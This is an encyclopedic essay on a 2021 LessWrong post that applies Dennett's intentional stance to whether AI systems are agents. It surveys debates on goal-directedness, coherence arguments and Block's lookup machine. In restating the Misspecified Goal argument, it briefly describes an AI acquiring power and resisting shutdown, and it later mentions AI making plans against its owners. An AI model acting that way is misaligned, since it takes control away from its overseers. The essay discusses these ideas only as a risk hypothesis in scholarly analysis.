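# "Grokking the Intentional Stance": a 2021 post on Daniel Dennett and what makes an AI an agent

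## The post and the dispute it entered

An agent is a system that acts on its own beliefs and goals. People are agents and rocks are not, but there is little agreement about bacteria, thermostats, chess programs or chatbots. What counts as an agent matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, because many of its predictions about advanced AI assume that such an AI will pursue goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent decades on this question, considering people, animals and machines. His answer rests on what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

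On 31 August 2021, jbkjr (2021), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, brought that answer to alignment researchers in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. (To grok something is to understand it intuitively.) The post appeared on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. jbkjr wrote it as a summer research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo as mentor. jbkjr reports having used the phrase "intentional stance" in their thinking for some time before deciding to read Dennett's original work. Much of the post summarises one chapter, "True Believers", from Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*.

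jbkjr draws two conclusions from it. Researchers should stop arguing about whether future AI systems will "be agents", and should debate how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent, going by the information they have. And people's own inner beliefs and desires, jbkjr holds, result from parts of the mind applying the intentional stance to other parts, or to the mind as a whole.

The first of these concerns a word that mattered a good deal in 2021. Alignment researchers had spent almost three years failing to agree on what it meant.

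### Why goals matter for AI risk

Alignment writers often discuss goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, and many use the term interchangeably with agency. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why it matters by examining what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, a very intelligent AI will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if its designers got those goals even slightly wrong, the best plan may be very bad for people. The AI will probably try to acquire power and resources, because they help with almost any long-term goal. It will also resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving its goals, as in the stock example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

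Most of this argument depends on the AI having a goal. A route planner can compute excellent routes across a continent without any tendency to acquire more computers or guard its power supply. If advanced AI could be intelligent in a similar way, researchers would have a different and perhaps easier safety problem. Shah thought this was possible in principle, and he worried that people say "it is pursuing a goal" whenever a system does impressive things they do not understand. An argument that started from that habit would treat ignorance about a system as evidence that the system will seize power, though he did not think anyone would endorse the argument when it was stated so baldly.

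A reader gave Shah another argument for expecting goal-directed AI in the comments. People with goals will be tempted to build machines that can achieve those goals better than they can, and their rivals will feel obliged to do the same. Shah agreed, though he thought this left room for solutions other than working out how to give a goal-directed AI the right goal. He disputed the stronger claim that intelligence by itself brings goals with it, whatever anyone chooses to build. The support for that claim came from the theory of rational choice.

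### Utility functions and the twitching robot

A utility function assigns each outcome, or each history of outcomes, a number for how strongly it is preferred. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a holiday by the sea, 6 to a holiday in the mountains and 0 to no holiday. A coin toss between the sea and no holiday then has an expected utility of 5, so the agent will choose the mountains.

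The usual reason given for why a rational agent's preferences should fit such a scheme is a family of results that alignment writers call coherence arguments. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original fruit and three pence less. More generally, if an agent departs from expected-utility reasoning, some other strategy would do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Proponents argue that a superintelligent agent would notice any such failure that people could notice, and so should look to people like a maximiser of expected utility. Many researchers regard such maximisers as dangerous.

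In December 2018, Shah objected to the last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that only twitches. If a random number generator makes the robot jerk left or right at each of three moments, there are eight possible histories. If the robot goes left, right, left, it gets the highest possible score under a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, so by this standard it is a perfect maximiser.

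Shah's own version works step by step. Call the complete rule for what a system does in every situation its policy. Then let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over three steps, the robot's policy scores 3 points, and any policy that departs from it along the way scores at most 2. The result holds whatever the robot does. If it breaks down at the fourth step, some utility function assigns 1 to the history in which that happens.

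Writing this function after the fact by copying out the behaviour is plainly a cheat, but Shah's point was that the theory permits it. Unlike the random robot, a machine that really plans to make the number of its future twitches as large as possible would have reasons to secure a power supply and to stop people from unplugging it. Both count as maximisers of expected utility, so nobody can tell from the label alone which of them to fear. One could rule out the copied function by requiring that utility depend only on how the world turns out, or that the function be simple. The danger may well follow from that added condition, but someone has to argue separately that real AI systems will meet it.

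Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence need not rule out any behaviour to matter, because it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. A system with conflicting internal preferences is under pressure to reform them, even if it looks consistent from outside. She guessed that such reforms would usually make the system more goal-directed, but did not claim to know how strong the pressure is.

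In another response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's construction, noting that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object brings about. He asked instead when it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximiser. For the twitching robot it never is, because the utility function is as long as the record of the twitches and nobody can write it down until the twitching is over. For a strong chess program it often is, because "it is trying to win" is short and tells you a great deal about how the game will end. This is very close to Dennett's idea, though Fernandez reached it from the mathematics of choice instead of the philosophy of mind.

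### Five tests for a definition

In January 2021, after several such proposals had appeared, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review on goal-directedness. They gathered the recurring intuitions and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition.

The post's first test responds directly to Shah. Goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions, or something different, such as goals framed in the system's own concepts. The second test is that a definition should provide a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more this explanation should improve on a mechanical one in accuracy or economy. For example, someone watching AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, cannot predict its exact next move from its aim of winning, but can predict that it will not play a terrible one.

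The third test is generalisation, by which the reviewers meant that a goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between habits, which are quick and easy but inflexible, and goal-directed action, which takes deliberation but copes better with change. The fourth test is that a more goal-directed system looks further ahead. The reviewers acknowledged that this test comes almost entirely from alignment research, where the worrying scenarios involve long-term plans. Neither the psychologists nor Dennett requires it.

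The last test concerns competence, which Shimi, Campolo and Collman divided into the ability to reach a goal at all and efficiency, meaning how quickly or fully the system reaches it. A system needs only enough ability for an observer to tell what its goal is, since a poor chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one. Efficiency should rise with goal-directedness.

The reviewers were reporting what the literature took for granted, not claiming that all five tests capture something essential. One reader questioned the whole procedure and thought it would be better to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and to drop the arguments if no such definition exists. The complaint seems fair, since an intuition can be common without having any bearing on whether an AI is dangerous. Shimi replied that nobody is likely to prove that no definition could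 make the arguments work, so one may as well start by making precise the cluster of ideas people already have.

The intentional stance does fairly well on the tests. It does well on explanation, which is built into it, and on generalisation, since Dennett expects a system with rich enough connections to the world to adjust its beliefs and behaviour when the world changes. It also fits the efficiency test, because it assumes rationality, and a more efficient system comes closer to being rational. It does badly on goals, because Dennett relies on the everyday notion of a desire and never specifies what can count as one. That notion may be enough to explain how people understand each other, but it is a poor guide to machines whose goals might be nothing like human ones.

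The reviewers' main complaint was that the words "better explained" are vague. An intentional system is one whose behaviour the intentional stance explains better than its rivals do, but "better" could mean more accurately, with less computation, or some mixture of the two. It is also unclear how many wrong predictions the explanation may make before one gives it up.

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychotherapist, shows why this matters. It picked out keywords in whatever the user typed and turned the user's statements back into questions. Users quickly grew attached to it, and Weizenbaum later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A user who credited ELIZA with sympathy and curiosity could expect more gentle questions, and would mostly have been right. Weizenbaum, who had the list of keywords, could work out the actual next sentence.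 ELIZA therefore has beliefs and desires if the better explanation is the one that serves the person at the keyboard, but not if it is the most accurate one anybody possesses. The stance as the reviewers found it does not settle which standard applies, and leaving the matter to intuition is risky because people readily see a mind in almost anything. The pull may be weaker when people watch a machine than when they talk to it. The reviewers cite an experiment by Marchesi and colleagues in which participants explaining a humanoid robot's actions slightly favoured mechanical accounts.

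Shimi, Campolo and Collman saw most promise in two more exact proposals. The first follows Fernandez and calls a system goal-directed when utility maximisation is the most efficient description of it, but nobody had yet said how to measure the simplicity this relies on. The second, from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, measures it in bits. Roughly, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well at it takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal does. A goal here includes a utility function and starting assumptions about the world. By this measure, the copied utility function gives the twitching robot almost no goal-directed intelligence, because describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the robot. The reviewers still found the definition hard to interpret and thought it needed much more study.

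jbkjr knew this work well. A footnote to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* calls the review the most detailed existing summary of Dennett's position that its author could find, and Shimi commented on drafts. The post does not supply the missing measure. jbkjr concedes that a more formal version of the stance is hard to produce for several reasons, and defends it as the best available place to start, on the ground that it describes more clearly than anything else how the human mind comes to see agents in the first place.

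The post drew 22 comments on LessWrong, eight of which also appear on the Alignment Forum. In one comment, Shah objected that the stance gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold in situations nobody has yet observed. The weekly Alignment Newsletter linked to the post on 15 September 2021. The post later came 69th in LessWrong's retrospective vote on 2021 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*.

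## Dennett's account of belief and the post's reading of it

There are two common views of belief, and in *True Believers*, the essay that jbkjr summarises, Dennett (1981) wanted to keep part of each. For a realist, asking whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether he has a virus. The answer is a fact about what is inside him, and other people can only make good guesses about it. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether he has style or talent, where the answer depends on what you are interested in. Dennett argued that belief is perfectly objective, but that you can detect it only by adopting a particular strategy for predicting behaviour, and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. He called anything this strategy predicts reliably an intentional system, and held that every intentional system is a believer "in the fullest sense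 of the word".

### Three ways to predict a robot

jbkjr illustrates Dennett's three predictive strategies with a housekeeping robot. Suppose it is in the hall when someone drops a cup of coffee in the kitchen, and you want to know what it will do. From the physical stance, you would work out the answer from its motors, wiring and battery and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks this always works in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the coffee dried. From the design stance, you assume that the robot will work as its makers intended, so you can ignore the wiring and read the manual. People use alarm clocks in this way without knowing whether they run on springs or batteries. The design stance covers only designed behaviour, though. To predict what an alarm clock will do when it is full of liquid helium, Dennett says, you have to go back to physics.

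From the intentional stance, you treat the robot as a rational agent. You assume that it wants the floors clean and heard the cup break, so you predict that it will go to the kitchen and mop up. You can predict this without reading the manual, and the prediction should still hold if someone leaves a chair in the doorway. But you can't predict details such as which wheel will turn first, just as you couldn't name AlphaGo's next move. Dennett reckons that in chess the stance typically narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

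The stance helps only if you know which beliefs and desires to attribute. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the ones the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. For beliefs, this means all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. jbkjr imagines people discussing AI in a pub where a football match is on television. Those who care about AI but not football will mostly form beliefs about the conversation.

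This rule attributes too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool also correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by and that he seems to see a snake on it.

To attribute desires to a system, Dennett starts with the familiar human list of survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. He then adds whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Strange or self-destructive desires, like false beliefs, need a special explanation.

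The list works because the person predicting and the person predicted are both human. In a footnote, jbkjr points out that without this shared starting point, the rules risk becoming circular when applied to an AI. You need to know what a system wants to tell which truths are relevant to it, and you need to know what it believes to tell what it will want as a means. With a thermostat or a chess computer, the designer's purpose breaks the circle. It is much less clear what breaks it when the designers are unsure what their system has learned to pursue, a case Dennett's essay does not discuss.

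### Are people rational enough?

Dennett also has to assume some level of rationality, and he starts with perfect rationality, meaning that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. He then revises downward as circumstances dictate. Any set of beliefs has infinitely many implications, but the predictor cares only about those that bear on what the system is about to do.

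In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stephen Stich (2011) objected that real people are too irrational for Dennett's account. An astronaut might send his craft into a spin because the on-board computer was down and he got the sum wrong by hand, or because he saw an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. These are ordinary explanations, but neither makes sense for an ideally rational system. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person did not know or an unusual desire, and only then question their rationality. Stich replied that if a boy at a lemonade stand gave him the wrong change, we would first assume that the boy is not very good at sums yet, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

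Stich found two defences in Dennett's writings. The hard line keeps the perfect ideal and says that the intentional stance fails where people fall short of it, so the predictor has to use the design stance instead. Stich thought this would make nonsense of the branch of psychology that studies how people's reasoning goes wrong. The soft line allows imperfect versions of the ideal, with limits on memory or reasoning built in. Stich preferred this, but doubted that anyone could say what a system ought to believe even in simple cases, such as whether a frog should believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. He thought people understand one another by comparison with themselves instead of with an ideal, which would explain why bizarre mistakes give them trouble but familiar ones don't.

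In his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) used both defences. He argued that people come close enough to the ideal for it to predict their behaviour, and that they can be rational without being flawlessly logical. He had already accepted in "True Believers" that when someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs they have. The drawback is that there may be no exact answer to what the boy believed about the change.

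Dennett may not need the assumption of rationality at all. A chapter in Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* points out that if a model in which people systematically misjudge certain risks predicts them better than a rational one, it is sensible to use it. That seems right, and most of Dennett's account would still hold. jbkjr quotes Dennett on rationality without further discussion, apart from a footnote naming Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who had argued that we cannot infer from behaviour alone both what someone wants and how they fall short in pursuing it.

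### The lectern and the Martians

If a thing counts as a believer whenever we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, the category may be far too wide. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put, since a rational agent with that belief and desire would do so.

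Dennett disqualified the lectern because the intentional stance adds no power to predict what it will do. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he had tailored its beliefs and desires to fit that, much as Shah tailored a utility function to the twitching robot. With people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior. jbkjr leaves out the lectern example, although it gives Dennett's answer to the worry that started the argument among alignment researchers.

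Another objection is that we may need the stance for people only because we are not clever enough to do without it. Dennett credits a version of this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and people are as simple to them as thermostats are to good engineers. They see clouds of particles where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, and they know enough physics to predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. If we are not believers from their point of view, then being a believer depends on who is observing, and we count as believers only to observers with our limitations.

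Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world, however well they predicted each movement. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers move as he dials and how his vocal cords vibrate. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled differently or someone else had placed the order. The Martians miss the pattern if they do not see that all these movements would amount to the same order.

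Dennett then imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. Both watch as she asks someone she calls "dear" whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle of something alcoholic in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know that the human who got out of the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

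Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as something that has beliefs and wants to win. He suggested disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but thought the flaw was more instructive than this fix because it shows that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. Someone in his Oxford audience objected that the Martian could also use physics to predict the Earthling's prediction. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car.

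jbkjr tells the story more briefly and draws a different moral. If the Martians could predict human society without treating anyone as an intentional system, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes, it seems fair to say that "we wouldn't 'really' be believers, to them", and this shows that intentionality is somewhat observer-relative. In Dennett's text that is where Nozick's objection leads, and Dennett's next sentence rejects it, because the Martians "would be missing something perfectly objective". The broker and Mrs Gardner, who carry the argument for rejecting it, do not appear in the post.

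jbkjr does go on to say that there are objective patterns in behaviour corresponding to beliefs and desires. This leaves the post in a halfway position, where the pattern is there for everyone but being a believer depends on who is looking. Dennett had once invited that reading. In earlier work he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he wanted to discourage the idea. People are free to adopt the stance or not, he now said, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. So the post's conclusion that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent owes more to jbkjr's version of the Martian story than to Dennett's.

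The post's reading does have some basis, though. Dennett dismissed the lectern because we learn nothing new by taking the intentional stance toward it. The Martians can already predict our behavior without the stance, so by that test alone they would have to dismiss us too. Dennett needed a way to say that a pattern is there whether or not a particular observer has any use for it.

### When a pattern is real

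Ten years later, Dennett supplied one in *Real Patterns* (1991), which considers a set of pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, producing five black squares, and random noise changed some of the dots. The simplest way to send someone an exact copy is to list every dot, which takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, it is much shorter to send the rule and a list of exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. Each exception takes ten bits to locate, so even thirty would take only 300. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the full list.

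Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A real pattern can still contain many errors. One of the pictures has 25 per cent noise. If that means a quarter of its dots are wrong, the rule and an efficiently coded list of exceptions take roughly 730 bits, fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. Someone who does not care which dots are wrong can give just the rule and the error rate.

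On this definition, attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help, because "it stays put" is already a shorter description. Attributing them to people does help. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck by supposing that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. Tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles would be hopeless. This shortcut exists even if a Martian doesn't need it.

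Observers do still have a choice, but only between patterns that both predict well. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she will not. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can put the failure down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that both patterns could be real and that no deeper fact need settle which of them gives Ella's true beliefs. In a footnote that cites "Real Patterns", jbkjr gets this right, writing that different minds may encode the same pattern differently, but that how well an encoding compresses or predicts what they observe is not at all subjective.

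### From thermostats to people

Much of the resistance to Dennett's view comes from the example of the thermostat, which turns the boiler on when it "believes" the room is too cold. Dennett was willing to allow it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too hot or that the boiler is off, but he said they have little content because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it believes some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

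Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, ears so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It can also choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. If someone moves it to a new environment, it will register the change and adjust its internal state. Eventually its states have only one sensible interpretation in practice, though never in principle, and at that point Dennett says that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds no "magic moment" in the progression from the simple thermostat to robots and people.

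Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this counted too many things as having beliefs. He proposed that attributing beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A fox may run, hide or swim, and its wish to escape the hounds connects these actions. Bennett's condition would exclude thermostats, because one simple mechanical description covers everything a thermostat does. The condition fits well with Dennett's own point about the many ways to order shares.

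jbkjr follows the thermostat argument closely and takes from it that behaviour comes first. People should not look for internal representations and then decide whether something has beliefs. They should find that the intentional stance works and then try to interpret some of the system's internal states as representations. Dennett does say this. But he also says that his apparently shallow test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer", because only a complicated and well-connected device could pass it in any but a trivial way. The post calls questions about internal workings secondary and gives this constraint much less weight.

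To clarify how far the constraint goes, Dennett separated two empirical claims that he thought people confuse. The first is that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in behaviour, the one the Martians missed. He regarded this as confirmed beyond doubt. The second is that a pattern in the brain with roughly the same structure produces the pattern in behaviour, so that each belief has a corresponding internal state whose parts match the parts of the sentence expressing the belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a theory of this kind, known as the language of thought.

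In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's theory to prove correct. He reasoned that small increases in what a system can do tend to make its design vastly more complicated, yet the brain handles this problem, and human language was the only known model of a representation system that could be extended without limit. He called this a good reason to pursue the theory but not a guarantee that it was true. By 1991 he was arguing for an alternative, in which many small processes together produce something close to rational order without any of them containing a copy of it. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although they are not written down anywhere in the bird. Like Dennett, jbkjr keeps the two claims separate, and suggests that probabilistic models might now be a better candidate than language for the machinery behind belief.

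## Whether an AI can "really" be an agent

When a machine behaves like an agent, people tend to ask next whether it really is one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* calls that question "fundamentally confused". jbkjr does not set out the reasons as a formal argument, but they come to this:

1. To be an agent is to be reliably predictable by the intentional stance.
2. Questions about what happens inside the system are secondary.
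3. How well the stance does, compared with the alternatives, depends on what the observer knows and can compute.
4. So no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent.

The definition at the top of this list does not mention observers, and for Dennett the success of the stance does not depend on them. Observers come in when jbkjr restates the definition "crudely" (the post's own word): if something looks to us like an agent, and we have no equally good or better way of understanding its behaviour, then it is one. Being an agent now means that the stance is a better way of understanding the behaviour than any other the observer has, and the conclusion follows easily.

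Thirteen of the post's 22 comments are part of a dispute over how far this conclusion extends. Gordon Seidoh Worley wrote that there is never an observer-independent fact about whether X "is" Y, for agents or anything else. dxu replied that the sky can have a colour even if I can never know for certain that it is blue. That is right, but it doesn't affect jbkjr's argument, which puts the observer into the definition and does not rely on anyone's uncertainty. Worley's agreement is more awkward for the post, because it treats agents like everything else. jbkjr accepts in a footnote that Dennett would say much the same about trees. Yet people do ask whether a banana plant is really a tree, and a botanist can give them a useful answer. If being an agent depends on the observer only in the way that being a tree does, it is hard to see why the question about AI should be confused.

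jbkjr's own example is GPT-N, meaning some future model in OpenAI's GPT series. Engineers train these language models to predict how a piece of text will continue. Suppose that with the right prompt GPT-N seems very much like an agent. We might explain this from the design stance, as the likeliest continuation of the prompt given an enormous amount of internet text. Or we might explain it mechanically, by tracing how its artificial neurons and circuits produced the output. If we can do neither, the post concludes, then GPT-N with that prompt really is an agent. The prompt matters here, since the same network with another prompt might not be one.

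*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) made a similar case for a real model, GPT-4. Thinking about graphics cards does not help people get useful answers from a chatbot, and knowing its design helps less than usual, because developers train a model to find solutions instead of writing them in. One reader replied that language models still showed "shocking gaps", such as made-up facts, where the stance stopped working. Another doubted that there is a single intentional stance. We can say that a thermostat wants the room warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, because we expect different things of thermostats and people. We would have to learn a new set of expectations for language models. If so, we learn little about what GPT-N will do by agreeing that it is an agent.

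### Looking inside

Richard Ngo, who mentored jbkjr's project, had argued in 2020 that alignment researchers needed a cognitive definition of agency, based on the processes inside a system, rather than a behavioural one, based only on what the system does. He first distinguished what engineers or evolution selected a system to do well from what the system itself wants. An AI could trade shares brilliantly and accumulate money without understanding how its wealth affects society. The AI need not share its designers' goal of making money.

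Ngo also thought that definitions which treat a system as a black box work poorly when the system is imperfect. A system can pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it, so we can't assume that its goal is whatever its actions best achieve. Someone who loses at chess to a child may be bad at chess or may be losing on purpose. Dennett can assume less rationality, as he does for people, but the game alone does not show how much less. Ngo concluded that we have to examine how the system thinks, and proposed six traits to look for.

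| Trait | What a system with it does | What lacking it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A sophisticated model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only plans how to split up a question |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever comes of it |
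| Scale | Takes account of effects that are distant in space and time | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between impulse and judgement |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offered the list as a starting point. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. The list also allows for a very intelligent system that scores low on several traits, a possibility that interests people who hope to build useful AI without the dangers of an agent.

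AlphaGo shows what we can learn by looking inside an AI. The full program searches through many possible games and picks moves that do well in many of them. One of its neural networks can play Go very well without any such search. Only the full program is planning in Ngo's sense, but an onlooker would struggle to tell from the moves which of the two was playing.

But Dennett held that interpretation has to start from behaviour. If so, nobody can read a machine's goals from its internals without first having some idea of what the machine does. Ngo's traits support this. To find that a system "understands" that it is part of the world, or "judges" one plan best, a researcher has to interpret its internals in much the same terms that the intentional stance applies to the whole system.

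jbkjr meets Ngo part of the way. The post allows that sufficiently advanced systems, especially neural networks, may turn out to have explicit internal representations of beliefs and desires. Researchers could then add internal criteria to the definition. It would cover fewer things, since bacteria and ants might drop out, but it would support more specific predictions about the things it did cover. jbkjr still insists that behaviour comes first.

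That is hard to maintain given a footnote in the post, which says that we can usefully draw a boundary round a concept only with some application in mind. For someone who studies how people come to see minds in things, behaviour is the natural place to draw it. But someone who wants to know which AI systems might make long plans against their owners' wishes may, by the same rule, have good reason to put planning first.

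### The magnet and the list

In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Chris Leong imagined a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a magnet is controlling it. Leong argued that "agent" refers to a cluster of properties. One is being predictable by the intentional stance, but people also expect an agent to have goals, to model what would happen if it acted differently, and to use those models to pursue its goals. The ball does none of this, so it is not an agent on its own.

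Dennett could reply that the observer has treated the wrong object as the intentional system. If a person is moving the ball with a hidden magnet under the table, the intentional system is the person, and the ball is more like the person's finger. Further tests would show this, because the ball would stop when the magnet was removed, even if it had seemed to want to reach the other side. But someone who had watched only one demonstration would have no reason to run those tests, and looking under the table would be quicker.

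Ned Block described a much harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A judge holds a typed conversation with a machine for an hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps the ones Block's Aunt Bertha might have made. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

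The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. On this view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might say to them, even though one thinks and the other does not. Block allowed that Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent too, so long as the machinery is not of the wrong sort.

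Block was writing about intelligence, but his example applies equally to belief and agency. A judge who assumed they were talking to Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and her wish to be polite, would predict the conversation very well.

The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the thing. Block worked out roughly how bad the problem is. Suppose that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. The list then needs

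(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that this does not matter. If someone claims that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to refute the claim.

The complaint helps Dennett more than Block allows. The list is an extreme case of the runaway growth in complexity that Dennett thought the brain must avoid. Any device we could actually meet that could sustain an open-ended conversation would have to avoid it too, so it could not be working from a list. Good enough behaviour is therefore strong evidence about how a system works inside. Block anticipated part of this, arguing that anyone who adds avoiding such growth to the definition of intelligence has conceded his point, because that is a condition on the system's insides. But Dennett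 need not add it to the definition, because physical limits already rule out such lists.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, offers another way out. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the processes that produce it. A defender of the post could also treat the list as Dennett might treat the ball, and say that the judge really is dealing with intelligent agents, the programmers, who did all their thinking in advance, as a letter writer does. Block's response to this argument was that such a list could in principle come into existence by chance, without any programmers.

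Block's machine seems to me a good reason not to reduce agency to predictability, but it gives us little reason to distrust the stance in practice. Block briefly mentions a more realistic worry. Most people talking for an hour get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine might match them with a much shorter list and some ELIZA-style tricks. A short test could then mislead a judge about how the machine works. The remedy is to run a longer, more varied test or inspect the program, but anyone who inspects the program is no longer treating internal questions as secondary.

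### Does an agent disappear once someone understands it?

The post's most surprising claim is that once you perfectly understand a system's mechanics, and can predict it better that way than from the intentional stance, the system "stops looking like 'an agent,' for all intents and purposes". jbkjr then says more mildly, in parentheses, that treating the system as an agent becomes one possible model among several, which you might still use when you need a quick answer.

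Only the milder version fits Dennett's view that the Martians miss a real pattern, however good their physics is. He suggested, in a rhetorical question, that it would be "intolerable" for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

The stronger version has odd results for AI. Suppose that researchers at a laboratory learn to trace every step of a model's computation while its customers keep chatting to it. The model would stop being an agent in the laboratory by the post's test, but remain one everywhere else, even though the model and its behaviour hadn't changed. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives a better account of what has changed. He expected programmers to anthropomorphise their laptops less than other people do, because they understand how laptops work. That is a believable claim about what *feels* like an agent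 to whom, but it doesn't show that a laptop is more of an agent when its user doesn't understand how it works.

What researchers find inside GPT-N also matters. If they found Block's list, they would have reason to stop calling it an agent. If they found that it represented a goal, compared several ways of reaching the goal and acted on the best, they would understand it mechanically and also have better grounds than before for calling it an agent.

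In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List gives a small example of how examining a model's mechanism can strengthen the case that it is an agent. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates, and he takes this as a sign that such models may have the representations of the world that agents need.

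List starts from Dennett's view but treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't what makes them able to. We also believe in gravity because it explains so much, but we don't think gravity consists of our explanations.

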